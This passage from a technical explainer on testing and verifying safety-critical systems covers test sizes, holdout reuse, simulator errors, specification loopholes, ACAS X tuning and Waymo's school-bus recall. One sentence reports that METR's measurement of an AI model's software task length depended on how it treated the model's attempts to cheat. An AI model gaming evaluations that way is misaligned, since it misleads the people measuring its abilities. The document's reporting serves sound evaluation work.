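The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For n = 20, the exact limit is about 14%, so 20 runs on a real robot without a failure are consistent with a design that fails one time in eight. The repaired model car in the RADIUM experiments failed once in 20 runs, which raises the limit to about 22%.

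Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give the number of clean runs needed to support a limit η with a chance δ of being wrong:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η)).

Lowering the limit requires many more additional runs than raising the confidence. For a limit of 1%, reducing the chance of error from 5% to one in a million raises the number of runs from the 299 in the first section to 1,375. Lowering the limit to 0.01% while keeping 95% confidence raises it to almost 30,000.

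The tester also has to choose n in advance. A test that permits one failure needs 473 runs for the same 1% limit. If a tester plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, the design gets two chances to pass. A design that fails in 1% of cases would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Reducing the number of runs

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the rate of rare failures. The tester draws disturbances from a distribution q(φ) that produces more failures than the ordinary distribution p₀(φ), then weights each failure by p₀(φ)/q(φ). The sum of these weights divided by the number of runs estimates the failure rate under p₀(φ).

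With its braking point at 60 m, the car from the first section fails in about 0.9% of cases, all of them with low friction and a long delay. Suppose the tester draws only friction values between 0.4 and 0.45 and delays between 0.4 and 0.6 s. These ranges contain 5% of ordinary cases, so the tester weights each failure by 1/20. About 18% of the runs fail, which gives the correct estimate of 0.9% after weighting. The tester needs about 1/24 as many runs as with ordinary sampling for the same precision.

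The tester can use old counterexamples to choose the corner, because the weights correct for that choice. But if the design also fails outside the corner, the estimate will be too low, no matter how many runs the tester makes. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the ordinary distribution reduces this risk. A failure outside the corner then gets a weight of 10 and is hard to overlook, although the tester still needs enough runs to find one.

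### Why a test set wears out

Suppose a designer tries 20 designs on the same 100 random cases. Each design has a true failure rate of 10%, but they fail in different cases. The chance that at least one design fails in five or fewer of the 100 is about 70%. If the designer picks that design and reports its score, its failure rate will appear to be 5% or less. This bias can arise even if the designer sees only the scores. A designer who can also see the failing cases could repair exactly those and leave similar ones unrepaired.

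Drawing new cases for each revision removes this bias, but every test is another chance for a bad design to pass by luck. If 20 designs each fail in 1% of cases and each gets its own test of 299 fresh cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Alamo and colleagues compensate by making each test larger than the one before. If a test permits no failures, the k-th test needs

(1/η) × ln(π²k²/(6δ)) cases.

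For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the first test needs 350 cases, the second 488 and the tenth 810. Ten tests need about 6,500 cases in total. The 95% confidence then covers all the tests together, and the designer may study the failures from each test before making the next revision.

A test that permits no failures can also be too strict. Alamo and colleagues give an example in which an acceptable design may fail in up to 10% of cases, and the best possible design fails in 7.4%. By their formula, testing even a million designs in succession would have less than a 2% chance of finding one that passes. They therefore let the tester permit some failures but require a larger test.

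### The reusable holdout

Fresh cases can be expensive. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a way to use one hidden set many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the designer and the hidden cases. Applied to failure rates, it works like this:

1. The designer submits a design, and the algorithm computes its failure rate on the designer's own random cases and on the hidden cases.
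2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the rate on the designer's own cases. The designer learns only that the two rates roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the rate on the hidden cases with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single hidden case can affect the answers, so the designer cannot gradually work out which cases the set contains. The number of questions the designer can ask grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them involve overfitting.

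Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier can be right more than half the time on such data. They built a classifier from the 500 variables that correlated best with the label in the training set, using only those whose correlation had the same sign in the hidden set. It appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets. When they queried the hidden set through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy.

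An error of four points is too large for a system that may fail in at most 1% of cases. The experiment also used a lower threshold than the proof requires. The theorem would require more than 500 million hidden cases to guarantee answers within one percentage point for 20 questions and a budget of five.

A plain verdict of pass or fail takes far fewer. Dwork and colleagues show that the risk of overfitting depends on how many different sequences of answers the designer could receive. If the designer stops at the first pass, only one sequence can lead to the tenth test, namely nine fails. The designs are then as good as a list fixed in advance, and Alamo and colleagues show that one test set can serve a fixed list of K designs if it contains

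(1/η) × ln(K/δ) cases.

Testing 20 designs on the same set of cases, with a failure limit of 1% and 95% confidence, takes 600 cases. Separate tests with the same overall confidence would take 12,000. The drawback of sharing the set is that the designer never sees the failing cases and has to find failures in some other way, such as with a falsifier.

### Did reuse ruin the image benchmarks?

Researchers have tested image classifiers on the same public test sets for years without this kind of protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and testing a decade's worth of models on them. They followed the original procedures for building the test sets as closely as they could.

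Accuracy on the new tests fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models barely changed, and the better models lost less. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If reuse of the old test images had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them on those images for longer. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' scores almost exactly matched the original ImageNet scores.

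This is reassuring for designers who reuse a large test set only to compare overall scores, but it is weaker evidence about a loop that searches for failures. In such a loop, a falsifier returns specific failing cases, often only a few, and the designer changes θ until they pass. The program repair tools in the study by Smith and colleagues worked similarly and overfitted badly.

Bias from reusing tests matters more when the reported failure rate is very low. Few users will notice if a classifier is one percentage point worse than reported, but if a car's failure rate is reported as 0.1% and understated by the same amount, the true rate is 11 times as high.

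### The scenario approach

The same random cases can sometimes both guide the design and support a guarantee. However, the limit d/(N + 1) from the previous section applies to the average over possible draws of the N cases, and an unlucky draw can give a much worse design. In the earlier example with six parameters and 599 cases, the chance that the design fails in more than 1% of cases can be as high as 45%.

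The *scenario approach* gives a limit that holds with a chosen confidence. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced it, and Campi and Simone Garatti later proved its main theorem in exact form. The problem must be convex in θ and have a single best solution for every draw. The designer draws N random cases and finds the best θ that passes all of them. The chance that this design's failure rate exceeds ε is then at most

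the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. This is also the chance of seeing d − 1 or fewer failures in N fresh cases when the true rate is ε. Optimizing d parameters over N random cases therefore gives as much assurance as testing a finished design on N fresh cases and seeing d − 1 failures. For the braking car, d is 1. If the designer sets θ to the longest distance needed in 299 random cases, there is 95% confidence that the car fails in less than 1% of new ones, without a separate test.

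Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, gives a simpler condition that is enough for confidence 1 − β:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d − 1).

(The bound also appears with d instead of d − 1.) With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, a design with six parameters needs about 4,000 cases and one with 454 needs about 94,000. Sharper formulas from Alamo and colleagues reduce these counts to about 3,000 and 58,000. Dawson and Fan's doorway problem has six parameters and their box-pushing problem has 454, but neither is convex, so the guarantee does not cover them.

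Optimizing over thousands of cases can be slow, whereas testing a finished design on them is usually fast. Calafiore therefore combines a smaller design problem with a large random test. If the design fails the test, the next round uses new design cases and new test cases. In one example with 11 parameters, the standard method needed 10,440 design cases to keep the failure rate below 0.5% with near certainty. Calafiore's method used 2,000 design cases and 63,000 test cases per round, and passed a design if it failed at most 0.35% of the test cases. It took 1.27 rounds on average and 224 seconds, compared with 2,790 seconds for the standard method.

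### Why counterexamples do not count as random cases

*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) describes the scenario approach as a randomized algorithm whose randomness comes from drawing the cases independently. A falsifier chooses each case because the current design fails in it, so only the randomly drawn cases must be counted in the sample size N.

The designer can still use counterexamples by collecting them before drawing the random cases. The counterexamples then act as extra fixed requirements on θ, and the theorem still holds as long as the problem remains convex and has a solution.

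*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that does not require convexity and whose guarantee accounts for the search for difficult cases. The algorithm starts with a fixed pool of N random cases. It finds the case that the current design handles worst, moves it to a training list and redesigns the system using that list. It repeats these steps until the design passes every case left in the pool. The redesign step can use any method, including neural network training.

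The guarantee is weaker the more cases the algorithm had to pick. If it picked ten cases from a pool of 1,000, the paper's formula gives 95% confidence that the design fails in at most 2.2% of new cases. If it picked 100, the limit rises to about 13%. The method resembles the counterexample loop from the third section, except that the search can choose only from a pool of random cases. This restriction makes the guarantee possible, but it also means the search will miss any failure too rare to appear in the pool.

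Paccagnan and colleagues allow any starting design, so a designer could first repair failures found by an unrestricted falsifier and then draw the pool. A test set of the same size can support a tighter upper limit on the failure rate (0.3% if all 1,000 cases pass), but those cases can't be used to improve the design.

### Other safeguards

A second verifier can find failures that the first cannot, as the passenger's-side crash tests and the unfamiliar adversaries of Vinitsky and colleagues did. The two should differ in search method as well as starting point. If a detector's gradients are unusable, more gradient searches won't help, but random sampling might. Once designers start repairing the failures the second verifier finds, they can overfit to it too. If it finds no failures, designers still can't estimate the failure rate unless its cases were chosen at random.

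A *regression suite* is a set of test cases that earlier designs failed and every new design must pass. It prevents the endless switching between two designs seen in the crosswind example, and it takes little extra work because the cases already exist. But because the new design was built to pass these cases, passing them is almost no evidence of how it will handle new ones. Old traffic scenes can also stop producing the conflict they were meant to test, as in the scripted tests of Rong and colleagues, so testers should record whether the conflict occurred.

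The evidence for repairing a design with a mixture of found and random cases is less consistent. Dawson and Fan's planner did much better when repaired with both than with random cases alone, but in the taxiing study only the additional random images helped. The right mixture probably depends on how many kinds of failure the random cases already contain.

There is also a theoretical argument for making only small changes to a trusted design. It comes from *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which Paccagnan and colleagues summarize. These bounds apply to a design drawn at random from a distribution Q, and compare Q with a distribution P that the designer fixed before seeing the N random cases. With confidence 1 − δ, the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by at most

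√( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) ),

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this margin is 2 percentage points if Q equals P, 7 points if KL is 100 and 22 points if it is 1,000. Staying close to the old design therefore limits overfitting, but the bound is too loose to certify a failure rate of 1% with this many cases. Small changes can also leave a serious failure in place, as the narrow prior did for the braking car in the fourth section.

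Independent testers may notice what designers overlook, such as the shadow problem in Boeing's taxiing system or the faulty verification code that Yang and colleagues found. But the testers also have to keep the test cases secret, because independence is not enough if the designers know the test, as they did with the driver's-side crash test.

### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these safeguards to test, with 95% confidence, whether a design fails in less than 1% of cases. It allows up to 20 submissions.

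1. Before the first revision, the designers and testers write down the requirement, the distribution of disturbances, the failure limit and the number of submissions.
2. The testers draw 600 random cases and keep them hidden.
3. The designers revise θ using any failures they can find, along with random cases of their own.
4. They freeze the design and run the regression suite and a second verifier. If either finds a failure, they return to step 3.
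5. The testers run the hidden cases and report only whether the design passed all of them. After a fail, the designers return to step 3. After a pass, the process ends.

| Data | May it guide revisions? |
|---|---|
| Counterexamples from the main falsifier | Yes |
| The designers' own random cases | Yes |
| The regression suite | Yes |
| Failures from the second verifier | Yes, but a later clean result from the same verifier is then weaker evidence |
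| The verdict on the hidden cases | Only as pass or fail |
| The hidden cases, their margins and the number of failures | No |

This test is so strict that a design with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance of passing all 600 cases. If the testers instead draw 1,900 cases and allow up to five failures, that design passes about 99% of the time, and they can still be 95% confident that a design that passes has a failure rate below 1%. They have to choose between the two versions of the test in step 1.

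If the designers can't make progress without seeing the hidden failures, the testers can release the whole set. It then becomes ordinary design data, and the testers draw a new, larger set. They also need a new set if anyone changes θ after the design passes, even to fix something minor.

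## Errors in the simulator and in the requirement

Hidden test cases can show that a design has overfitted to the failures found earlier. But testers often run these cases in the designer's simulator and score them against the designer's requirement. If the simulator or the requirement is wrong, a design can pass every test and still fail in use.

### Why optimization makes simulator errors worse

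Suppose a designer compares 100 braking systems in a simulator. Each one actually stops the car 1 m too late. The simulator's error varies from system to system, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. A system picked at random has a 16% chance of looking safe in the simulator. But the designer picks the system with the best simulated margin, and that margin will be about +1.5 m on average. With 1,000 systems, the best margin would average about +2.2 m.

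The search therefore favours designs whose performance the simulator overestimates, even if the simulator is right on average. Running more simulations of the chosen design doesn't reveal the problem, because the same error affects all of them.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *simulation optimization bias*. Their simulator has uncertain parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. The designer draws n sets of these parameters and picks the θ with the highest average reward across them, written R(θ). Then

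E[ max over θ of R(θ) ] ≥ max over θ of E[ R(θ) ],

where E is the average over all possible draws. The left side is the score that the designer can expect to see for the chosen design. The right side is the best true average that any design can reach, so the score tends to be too high. The bias shrinks as n grows. However, the formula assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the draws, so it does not cover a fault that every simulated system shares.

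### Designs that worked only in simulation

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples of such faults from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly make random changes to designs and keep the best results. In 1997, Robert Feldt used such an algorithm to design software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable that catches the aircraft. Almost immediately, the algorithm produced solutions that scored as nearly perfect. They created a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator reported no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

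In another case, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The algorithm produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, which added energy that made the robots vibrate across the floor. Because the length of the time step depended on the design, the algorithm could raise the score by producing designs that were simulated less accurately.

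Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions, partly for how surprising they were, so the collection does not show how often such exploits occur.

### Simulated failures replayed with a real car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured how well simulated results carry over to a real car. They used VerifAI, the toolkit from the taxiing study, to test a Lincoln running Apollo, the open-source driving system. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The disturbances are when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. The car's centre must stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's centre.

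About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases violated this requirement. The researchers chose two of these failures, three passing cases close to failures, and two among other passing cases. They then ran all seven on a closed track, with a dummy on a motorized platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Runs with the same result on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
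| Passed | 5 | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs. The case that passed in simulation but failed on the track had a simulated margin of 3.35 m, wider than the margin in one of the two cases chosen as clearly safe. The shares are uncertain because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the failures and 68% to almost 100% for the passes.

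The simulator could also miss most real failures despite the 93.3% figure. If 62.5% of the 2% of cases that failed in simulation also fail on the track, those failures make up 1.25% of all cases. If 2% of the remaining cases fail on the track, they make up almost 2% of all cases, so most real failures would occur in cases that passed in simulation.

Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of the mismatch:

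- The car may start from a slightly different position because of GPS error.
- The simulator may model the car's motion imperfectly, and the operators started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.
- The simulated lidar returns fewer points than the real one, and the simulated images are artificial.
- The driving software runs on different hardware in the car, which changes its timing.

The researchers simulated each of four track runs five times, using the actual timings and positions from the track, to separate errors in carrying out the test from errors in the simulator. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Even the five simulations of the same run differed, because the driving software or its connection to the simulator was not deterministic, and an engineer with such a system cannot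 replay a failure exactly. The researchers conclude that their simulator was good enough to find useful track tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

### Newer comparisons

In RADIUM's model-car trial, the original controller failed far more often on the track than in simulation. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both this kind of error and the reverse. They tested two driving systems on a small car, one a neural network that steers from camera images and the other a system that detects obstacles by lidar and plans a path around them. They also used *mixed reality*, in which the real car drives on the real track but a computer adds virtual obstacles to its sensor data.

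| System and test | Failures, real car | Failures, simulation | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

An engineer who relied on the simulator would have fixed a problem the camera network did not have and missed its weakness in the unfamiliar room. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, the real car passed all eight runs. The lidar system's failures therefore came from perception, which was too easy in the simulator.

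Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, searched for small patches of image noise that make a camera-guided rover fail, then tested a selection of them on the real rover. Of the patches that caused a failure in simulation, 95% also caused one in reality, but the simulation had predicted only 67% of the real failures. A designer could therefore trust nearly all the failures found in this simulator but could not assume that it had revealed every failure.

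Engineers in industry report mixed experiences with the realism of simulators. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), practitioners found that simulated failures matched those they had seen on real robots, although one would still retest in the real world. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test driving systems, said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. A simulator may therefore be adequate for testing a planner but not perception.

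Few studies directly compare test results from simulated and real driving. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the difference between the two. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the system passed its tests or how often a driver had to take over.

### Ways to correct for simulator errors

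A designer can treat the simulator's errors as additional disturbances, so that the verifier checks the design against a range of simulators. For example, if the braking car's simulator may underestimate the braking distance by up to 10%, including this error in φ raises the worst case from 63 m to 12 + 1.1 × 51 = 68.1 m.

Muratore and colleagues do this by applying domain randomization to the simulator's physical parameters. They stop training when the current controller does nearly as well as the best controller for a sample of simulators. They trained controllers for two balancing tasks entirely in simulation, and the controllers worked on the real machines without further training. However, a range of parameters covers only errors that the designer has thought of. Varying the aircraft's mass would not have fixed the overflow in Feldt's simulator. A range that is too wide can also lower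 performance, as it did for the simulated robot Half-Cheetah.

Another option is to fit the simulator to recorded runs. This works best for conditions similar to those in the recordings. For the small car in the 2025 study, the simulated turning circle was 0.16 m too small in right turns but 0.81 m too small in left turns, an error of 45%. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that whoever calibrated the simulator used right turns. The problem gets worse if a revised design behaves in ways that the old one never did. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) notes that a model fitted separately for each state and action keeps the simulator's original estimate for any action that nobody has tried.

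Physical tests can check such conditions, but they take a lot of labour. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to complete around 25 runs. With so few runs available, it makes sense to use them where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, for example on unusual lighting, manoeuvres missing from the recordings and cases near the line between pass and fail. A sudden large improvement in simulation, like Feldt's, is another good reason to run a physical test. Mixed reality lets the car face virtual obstacles without risking a real collision.

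Tests chosen in this way can miss faults in parts of the simulator that the engineer trusts. Part of the budget should therefore go to random cases. If the tester runs each random case both in reality and in simulation, the results can correct a simulated average:

corrected average = average of many simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs.

Suppose the real margins have a standard deviation of 3 m. The average of 20 real runs then has a standard error of 0.67 m. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.5 m, the correction reduces the standard error to about 0.11 m. But if the simulated margins vary as much as the real ones and are uncorrelated with them, the differences have a standard deviation of 4.2 m and the standard error rises to 0.95 m, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026)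 also notes that such corrections depend on how faithful the simulator is.

The engineer can also update the simulator after each test, but one result may have several explanations. Suppose the braking car needs 30.7 m on a dry road with quick brakes, 4 m more than the simulator predicts. The result fits exactly if the brakes take another 0.2 s to act, or if they are about 15% weaker than assumed. On the most slippery road with the longest delay, the extra 0.2 s gives a stopping distance of 67 m, while the weaker brakes give 72 m. If the engineer adds the delay when the brakes are in fact weak, the optimizer may set θ to 67 m and the car will overshoot by 5 m. A second test on a slippery road would show which explanation is right.

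This works only if some setting of the simulator matches reality. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* points out that when none does, running an experiment and updating on the result can even make matters worse.

Each correction also fixes only the fault that was found. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms in which the algorithm first placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the next results violated a different physical law. The engineer has to run the verifier again after any correction, because earlier passes came from the uncorrected simulator.

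### Requirements that leave something out

A perfect simulator does not make up for an incomplete requirement. Suppose the designer of the braking car can also set its speed, and the requirement covers only collisions. Driving more slowly increases the margin under every disturbance, so the speed with the largest margin is zero. A formal proof would not reveal the problem, because a stationary car does meet the requirement.

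Requiring the car to reach its destination within a certain time rules out this design. But the optimizer can still sacrifice anything else the requirements omit, such as the safety of the traffic behind the car.

Lehman and colleagues give several examples of this problem. GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolution, was used to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another project, the tests limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that stayed under the limit by sleeping forever.

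A revised requirement can still contain a loophole. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures grew a long pole and tipped over head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. Scores had improved almost tenfold, and Krcah discovered why only by watching the creatures move.

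The same problem matters if AI systems do the designing. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, and the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

### When a failure should change the requirement

Sometimes the design is acceptable and the requirement is at fault. In the track test of Fremont and colleagues, some runs violated the 2.5 m limit although the car had not come close to hitting the dummy, because the researchers measured distance from the car's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the centre, but the sides are only 0.95 m from it. Ignoring the pedestrian's width, a run therefore fails if someone is 2.4 m to the side of the centre, which is 1.45 m from the car, but passes if someone is 2.6 m straight ahead, which is only 0.5 m from the bumper.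 The researchers plan to measure between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian instead.

Before changing θ, an engineer should therefore check whether a failure also occurs on the real system and whether it is harmful. If it occurs only in simulation, the simulator needs correcting. If it occurs in reality but is harmless, the requirement may need to change. But one real run without a violation is not enough to dismiss a simulated failure, because in the case that led to the collision, the car violated the requirement in only two of its four track runs.

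Changing a requirement after a failure also makes it easy to excuse a bad design. Someone other than the designer should approve the change, and the testers should rescore all earlier runs, including those that passed. A run that passed before could fail under the new distance measure because the pedestrian was half a metre in front of the bumper.

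## How the loop is run for aircraft and road vehicles

The loop runs much more slowly for aircraft than for driverless taxis. Engineers spent years testing and retuning a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft before it went into service. Driverless taxi companies change their software within weeks of a failure, while the cars keep carrying passengers.

### Collision-avoidance advice computed from costs

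Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS has substantially reduced the risk of mid-air collisions, but its logic is difficult to modify (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*, 2013). It also alerts pilots during many normal, safe operations (US Federal Aviation Administration, *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, 2014).

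MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the successor, ACAS X, for the FAA. Its engineers specify a probabilistic model of how the aircraft may move and a penalty for each undesirable event. A computer then works out which advice has the lowest expected penalty, so the engineers don't write a rule for each situation. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) sets out this approach, and *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) develops it further.

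Dynamic programming starts at the moment the aircraft are closest, when the outcome is known, and works backwards in small time steps. At each step, it compares the expected penalty of every possible instruction for each combination of relative altitude, climb rates and current advice, assuming the best instructions are given from then on. The result is a large table that the system uses in flight.

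The design parameters θ are the costs, because the costs and the model determine the table. The disturbances φ include the other aircraft's movements, sensor noise and the pilot's response. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) names noisy sensors and variable pilot behaviour among the main reasons such a system is hard to build.

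The penalty for an alert controls the balance between collisions and needless alerts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1, and the system decides once per encounter whether to alert the pilot. It should then alert whenever doing so lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than the penalty for an alert. Of 10,000 encounters, 9,000 are mild, 900 moderate and 100 severe. An alert lowers the risk from 0.1% to 0.02% in a mild encounter, from 2% to 0.4% in a moderate one and from 30% to 3% in a severe one.

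| Cost of an alert | Encounters with an alert | Expected near-collisions |
|---|---|---|
| So high that the system never alerts | 0 | 57 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 15.6 |
| 0.0005 | 10,000 | 8.4 |

Lowering the cost from 0.05 to 0.01 prevents one near-collision for about every 63 extra alerts. Lowering it again to 0.0005 takes 1,250 extra alerts for each near-collision prevented. The last row is accurate only if pilots still obey the alerts. If constant alerts led them to ignore one in five, the expected number of near-collisions would be 18.1, more than with a tenth as many alerts.

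The real calculation is harder because the system can also wait. A few seconds later the danger may have passed, but if it hasn't, the pilot has less time to react.

### Simulated encounters, stress tests and flight tests

Engineers need realistic encounters to test the table. Lincoln Laboratory's model of American airspace used 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites, while earlier models had used a few thousand at most (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). A simulator generates the aircraft's movements from such a model, adds sensor errors, works out whether the system would issue an instruction and tracks the outcome. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) reports that ACAS X has gone through millions of simulated near misses.

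If the simulations contain too many alerts or near-collisions, the engineers change the costs, recompute the table and test again. Holland and colleagues tuned the system this way to make it safe, suited to normal air traffic and acceptable to pilots. Adjusting the costs is much easier than rewriting the rules of TCAS, but one change can alter the advice anywhere in the table, so the engineers have to repeat all the tests.

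Random encounters seldom end in a near-collision, so researchers also used *adaptive stress testing*, a falsifier that looks for the most likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two planes passing within 100 feet (30 m) of each other vertically and 500 feet (150 m) horizontally. The simulator is too complicated for the search to control every part directly, so at each step the search chooses a seed for the simulator's random number generators. The search can replay any failure by reusing the same seeds.

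The search scores each run by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of its steps, which gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole run. A failure that needs three events, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores −6.9 and ranks above one that needs a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which scores −9.2. A run that ends without a near-collision scores negative infinity.

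*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how members of the ACAS X validation team applied this search to FAA prototypes in encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also ran a differential version, which compares the new system with TCAS and looks for likely encounters in which only the new system fails. Designers in other fields could look for regressions the same way, by comparing a new design with its previous version.

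Both the tuning and these tests depended on simulators, so the engineers also needed evidence from real aircraft. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of how such systems gain approval, the ACAS X team flew two major series of scripted encounters during the development of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. Engineers use such flights to check the simulation tools and find problems that require changes to the design or the tests. In a later evaluation, the team flew ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months.

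### How Waymo changed its software for school buses

Driverless taxi companies also learn from failures on public roads. Their US recall filings, published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), are among the most detailed accounts of how they do this, although the companies write the filings themselves.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus and then drove past it. An existing feature made the cars move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that change, the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle,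 and the car would set off to clear the way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records the first known failure |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
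| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. The repair took eight weeks from the first known failure to the last installation. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault in that period. It reported that the fix had passed validation but did not describe the tests in the filing.

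The Austin school district kept its own count, using cameras on its buses. On 24 November, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about the district's 19 documented incidents and its request that the cars stay off the roads at school pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service.

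Waymo also brought two cars to Austin for a four-hour test with seven school buses from different manufacturers. A school official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January. Pickford, a district police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

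### A second cause of the same failure

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, examined the violation of 12 January and gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

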